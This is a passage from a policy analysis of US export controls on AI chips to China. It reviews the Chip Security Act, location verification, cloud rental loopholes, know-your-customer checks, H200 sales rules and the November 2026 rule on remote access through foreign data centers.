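Congress took up the idea in May 2025 with the Chip Security Act. As introduced, the bill would have required location verification on controlled chips within six months, and exporters would have had to tell BIS if a chip stopped confirming that it was outside the countries of concern. Later versions are looser. The text that Representative Bill Huizenga proposed for the annual defense bill, Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for controlled chips sent abroad. Commerce could choose among these mechanisms, and vary them by region and company:

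- periodic on-site audits or inventories
- periodic statements by a US-based or otherwise trusted company that all its chips are accounted for
- location checks by ping
- any other method that Commerce thinks would show, with significant confidence, that a chip has not gone to a country of concern.

Under the second option, a US-based company would have to keep continuous and secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. An American cloud provider with its own data center in Malaysia might qualify, but a company that sells servers to Malaysian customers would not.

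Commerce would also be allowed, but not required, to keep a registry of the location and current user of every controlled chip abroad, and it could demand the information it needs for this. The version of the text that a House committee approved in March 2026 said the final rule would include a duty to report chips whose location can't be confirmed, but the June text says only that it "may". Commerce could waive the requirements altogether if it found, among other things, that they put an undue burden on American competitiveness.

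The bill doesn't provide for anything like the inspection force that Fist and Grunewald had in mind. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million over about five years. They would write regulations, process licenses, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Companies would presumably do most of the checking.

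Laiba Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal background, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that "periodic" audits need not be random. An owner who knows when auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment first, which is why nuclear inspections include random visits. She is right about the wording. Commerce could still require surprise visits in its rules, but it could also settle for scheduled audits, and the Super Micro defendants allegedly deceived inspectors even though no law guaranteed them advance notice.

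The chip industry's main objection is that tracking is unproven. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, in Tech Policy Press, argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because the chips sit inside servers that are often part of complicated systems. This argument is stronger against continuous tracking than against occasional pings. Google already tracks its own AI chips across its data centers, according to two sources in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. This is some evidence that the technology works, though Google is tracking chips in its own buildings and has no reason to evade the tracking.

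Nvidia belongs to the association but may be less doubtful in private. Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsored the bill and has an obvious interest in calling it practical, told *MIT Technology Review* in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". He added that they never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

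Nvidia's actions soon made his account more believable. On 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive was due to testify in the Senate, the company said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software will verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia will also send inspectors to check chips on site, according to Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026).

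This is the closest anyone has come to the program the article proposed, but a company that profits from selling the chips will run it. CSET had advised having a third party certified by BIS run it, to avoid this conflict of interest. The announcement covers neoclouds, so it may not reach shell companies that buy a few servers from a reseller. Nvidia gave no start date. Voltgrid News reports that the software covers 100,000 chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported.

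## Have the rules closed the cloud and overseas-company loopholes?

In 2023, a company in Beijing could legally train a model on chips in a Malaysian data center, and checks on the chips' location would not detect this. BIS has since stopped Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries from openly buying controlled chips, and in November 2026 it began to require licenses for chips going to foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies on a large scale. Chinese companies can apparently still rent from data centers inside the United States, and American cloud providers do not seem to be required to run the customer checks that Fist, Heim and Schneider wanted.

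### Why renting was legal

Export controls cover goods, software and technology that cross a border or change hands abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) advised, in reply to an inquiry, that providing cloud computing capacity is a service, which the export rules do not cover. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) took the same view of letting customers use software in the cloud without downloading it. Both replies came years before anyone rented thousands of chips to train a language model.

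BIS also treated the customer, not the cloud provider, as the exporter, according to CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, written in spring 2023. The company that owned the chips therefore had no duty to find out who was using them. A Chinese cloud company could buy controlled chips for a data center in Virginia, because the chips never left the United States.

CSET found one way to restrict cloud services under the existing regulations. BIS can forbid "U.S. persons" (American citizens, residents and companies, and anyone on US soil) from supporting certain activities abroad, and could arguably have forbidden them from renting China access to controlled chips. CSET advised against this because a foreign provider could get around the ban by keeping Americans off its China sales team, and no other country had an equivalent law. A provider would also break the rule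 only if it knew it was serving China, and nothing required it to find out.

### Screening customers

Fist, Heim and Schneider preferred KYC checks to a blanket ban. The checks depend on how many chips a customer rents, so they would affect only the small minority of customers who train large models. But a customer who wants 5,000 chips can avoid the checks by opening ten accounts in ten names or by renting from several providers.

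Banks have the same problem with cash, but the article partly misdescribes how they deal with it. It says that "Suspicious Acts Reports" cover both transactions above $10,000 and transactions that might signal a crime. These are two separate reports, according to *Bank Secrecy Act Forms and Filing Requirements* from FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects them. A bank files a currency transaction report whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whatever the reason. It files a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks suspicious.

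The mistake doesn't undermine the case for KYC, but a cloud version would have to require reports on all large customers, on suspicious customers, or on both. Providers would have little room for judgment if they had to report every customer who rents more than, say, 1,000 controlled chips. Reports on suspicious customers would depend on a provider's willingness to question someone who is about to pay it a lot of money.

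The cash rules also address split accounts. According to the IRS, a bank must add together a day's transactions if it knows they are by or for the same person, and must record whom the customer is acting for. A cloud provider would have to do the same with customers who come through shell companies.

The banking comparison is weaker for data centers abroad. Dollar payments keep passing through American banks, but a Malaysian data center needs American technology mainly when it buys its chips. Fist, Heim and Schneider hoped that allies would adopt similar checks, as many countries have adopted the anti-money-laundering standards of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body.

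In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a KYC rule. American cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule was broader than the article's proposal because it applied to foreign customers of any size, but its main purpose was to stop hackers from hiding behind American servers. President Biden left office without issuing a final version. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI training requirement on his first day back, and no final rule appears to have followed.

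### Chips for overseas subsidiaries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had more success with the companies that buy chips. In October 2023, a year after the original controls, it published an update that closed two gaps the article had barely covered.

One loophole was the threshold for data exchange speed, which had let Nvidia sell the A800 and H800. CSIS adds that a maker could also understate the speed, or sell a chip with a "configurable" speed that the buyer could change later. BIS dropped the speed test, as Access Partnership's *Biden Administration expands semiconductor export restrictions* describes. Any data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more then needed a license, regardless of its data exchange speed.

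BIS also added a test of performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needed a license if its density was at least 5.92. Without this test, a buyer could have replaced each large chip with several small ones that used the same technology and each had a TPP under 4,800. The A800 has a TPP of about 5,000 and the H800 about 15,800, so both now needed a license. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of about 2,370 is just under the 2,400 at which milder controls began for chips of its density.

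The other loophole involved Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Under the 2023 update, an exporter needs a license to send a controlled chip anywhere in the world if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore therefore faces the same restriction as Alibaba itself.

So a subsidiary could no longer openly buy chips for its parent to use from China, but it could still rent them. A Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could lawfully buy the chips, fill a data center with them and lease the whole building to a Chinese customer for years. The test also works only if the seller can identify the buyer's ultimate parent, and Megaspeed's complicated ownership shows how hard that can be.

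The Entity List had a similar gap, because its restrictions didn't cover a listed company's subsidiaries unless BIS had listed them too. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. Six weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the change until 9 November 2026, or later if it extended the suspension. The gap matters more for ordinary processors, like the ones China's nuclear weapons laboratory bought, than for advanced AI chips, because the ultimate-parent test for those chips already covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries.

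In its last days, the Biden administration made one more attempt with the AI Diffusion Rule, officially the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system with different terms for different groups of countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the rule's steps toward restricting cloud access as limited. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

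### Selling the H200

The Trump administration then loosened the ban on sales. Since 15 January 2026, BIS has reviewed some applications to sell advanced chips to China case by case instead of refusing them automatically. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, a chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, meets both conditions. Its TPP of about 15,800 is nearly seven times that of the H20.

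Under the official text in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States, and an independent laboratory must examine every shipment before it leaves. The Chinese buyer must also run "rigorous" KYC checks to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. A Chinese data center that buys H200s must therefore screen its users, as the article recommended for American cloud providers, but BIS has few ways to check that it does. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* also predicts that the policy will be hard to enforce, and criticizes it for giving China high-end chips it would not otherwise have.

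*America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China*, by Janet Egan and Heim, builds on the 2023 article's point about control to argue for renting chips to Chinese customers. Once Nvidia has sold a chip, its Chinese owner can use it for years, whatever happens between the two governments. An American provider can monitor how a customer uses a rented chip and stop the service if the customer turns out to work for the military or if the US government changes its policy.

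This seems right as a comparison between renting and selling, but it depends on screening that Washington has not required. A provider that doesn't know who its customer is has no reason to cut it off. Cutting off a customer also doesn't undo the training, because the customer may already have downloaded the finished model and can run it on other chips. Renting with good checks is clearly safer than selling if the aim is to keep chips away from the Chinese military. But a rented chip still adds to the total computing power of Chinese AI companies for as long as the rental lasts, which matters if the aim is to limit that total.

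### The rule of November 2026

By 2026, on Schneider's estimate, renting had become a large part of China's supply. BIS released a rule on renting abroad on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the aim as preventing circumvention through data centers "in third countries". ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

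BIS required a license for supplying controlled chips to some data centers, rather than declaring that renting chips is an export. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports a controlled chip, sends it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country needs a license if they know it will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

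An H100 does about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The threshold in H100s is therefore:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760

The same threshold equals about 2,400 A100s, or roughly 300 of the newer B200s. It is low enough to cover anyone training a large model. TrendForce estimated that a GPT model would need 30,000 A100s, which is about 150 million TPP, more than twelve times the threshold. But a military laboratory that needs tens or hundreds of chips for a specialized model could rent them without reaching it.

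An operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a customer's computing across several buildings, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites networked to share work and data as one system. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers. This would work poorly for training one large model, since the chips have to exchange data constantly. It would work much better for running a finished model, since separate sites can answer separate users.

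The rule also covers changes in how the chips are used. If a data center bought its chips to serve Malaysian banks and later switches to serving Chinese AI companies, the switch can require a license, even if the current owner had no part in the original export. The rule still applies to chips built into a foreign-made server.

Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions", which suggests that BIS would enforce the rule mainly by restricting their supply of new chips. A company that expects to buy more Nvidia chips will probably comply, but one that is satisfied with the chips it has may take the risk. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable", which is understandable given the two opinions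 that renting was outside the export rules.

Part of the rule resembles the know-your-customer checks in the article. Data centers and chip exporters must check for direct or indirect ownership ties to China and the other listed countries, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). Overseas data centers that serve companies in those countries must also identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

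A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips will be diverted there. BIS can now examine buyers before a sale, but a shell company may still pass the review, and smugglers can move to other countries. Some of the shipments C4ADS traced went through India, which is not among the five.

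Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this country requirement if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a local competitor.

### Data centers inside the United States

The rule does not appear to reach data centers in the United States, because it applies to exports, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country, not to domestic sales. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another law firm, Wiley, also says the rule targets data centers in third countries, and concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud services without overturning it.

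Apparently, then, a Chinese company can still rent thousands of H100s in Virginia without a license. Fist, Heim and Schneider preferred this to Chinese companies renting abroad, but they assumed the providers would check who their customers were. The article proposed these checks for data centers in the United States, but the government now requires them of foreign data centers and apparently not of domestic ones.

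The article was too pessimistic about foreign providers. It suggested export conditions for uncooperative Chinese cloud companies, and BIS has now applied those conditions to data centers abroad, regardless of who owns them. This can work because nearly every advanced chip falls under US export rules, as was already the case in 2023.

### Objections to the rule

BIS says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This matters because the rule is complicated, and BIS will have to decide which data centers count as linked and what a supplier should have known about a customer's customers.

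Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or videos for social media users, are also exempt. They are a large and mostly harmless business, but the same chips can train a language model, so the exemption is safe only if the data center operator can tell what its customer is running.

Fist, Heim and Schneider objected that a ban would send customers elsewhere. That objection is weaker against this rule, because foreign providers that want American chips have to follow it too. Chinese companies could still turn to Chinese chips, smuggled chips or licensed H200s, and using Chinese chips would help the domestic industry that Washington wants to hold back.

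The article called for allies to share enforcement. Commerce now says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or additions to the Entity List. Singapore's ministries said they "do not condone" the use of Singapore to get around other countries' laws, and that they were asking local companies how the rule would affect them. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027 and can still revise the rule.

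### The bills in Congress

Congress could close the remaining gap at home. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or the cloud, so BIS would no longer have to regulate that use indirectly through chip exports. The House passed a first version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a new version on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

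The Institute for Security and Technology understands the bill to cover some foreign use of computers inside the United States, and thinks implementing it would require KYC-style checks. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, similarly tells companies to prepare to verify customers and document transactions. Such checks would come close to the article's second proposal, but the bill only gives BIS the authority to regulate, and BIS would still have to write the rules.

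The Carnegie Endowment reports that industry groups and foreign governments are wary of giving BIS such broad authority over an international service. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* raises the opposite concern, that the Senate version of the bill defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

The Chip Security Act, which includes location checks, had also not become law at the start of December 2026. Huizenga had proposed adding it to the annual defense bill, which Congress passes nearly every year and often uses to carry measures that have stalled on their own. On 3 December, Congress was still considering stricter chip controls for that bill, and lawmakers wanted Trump's approval before going ahead, according to the Washington Sun.
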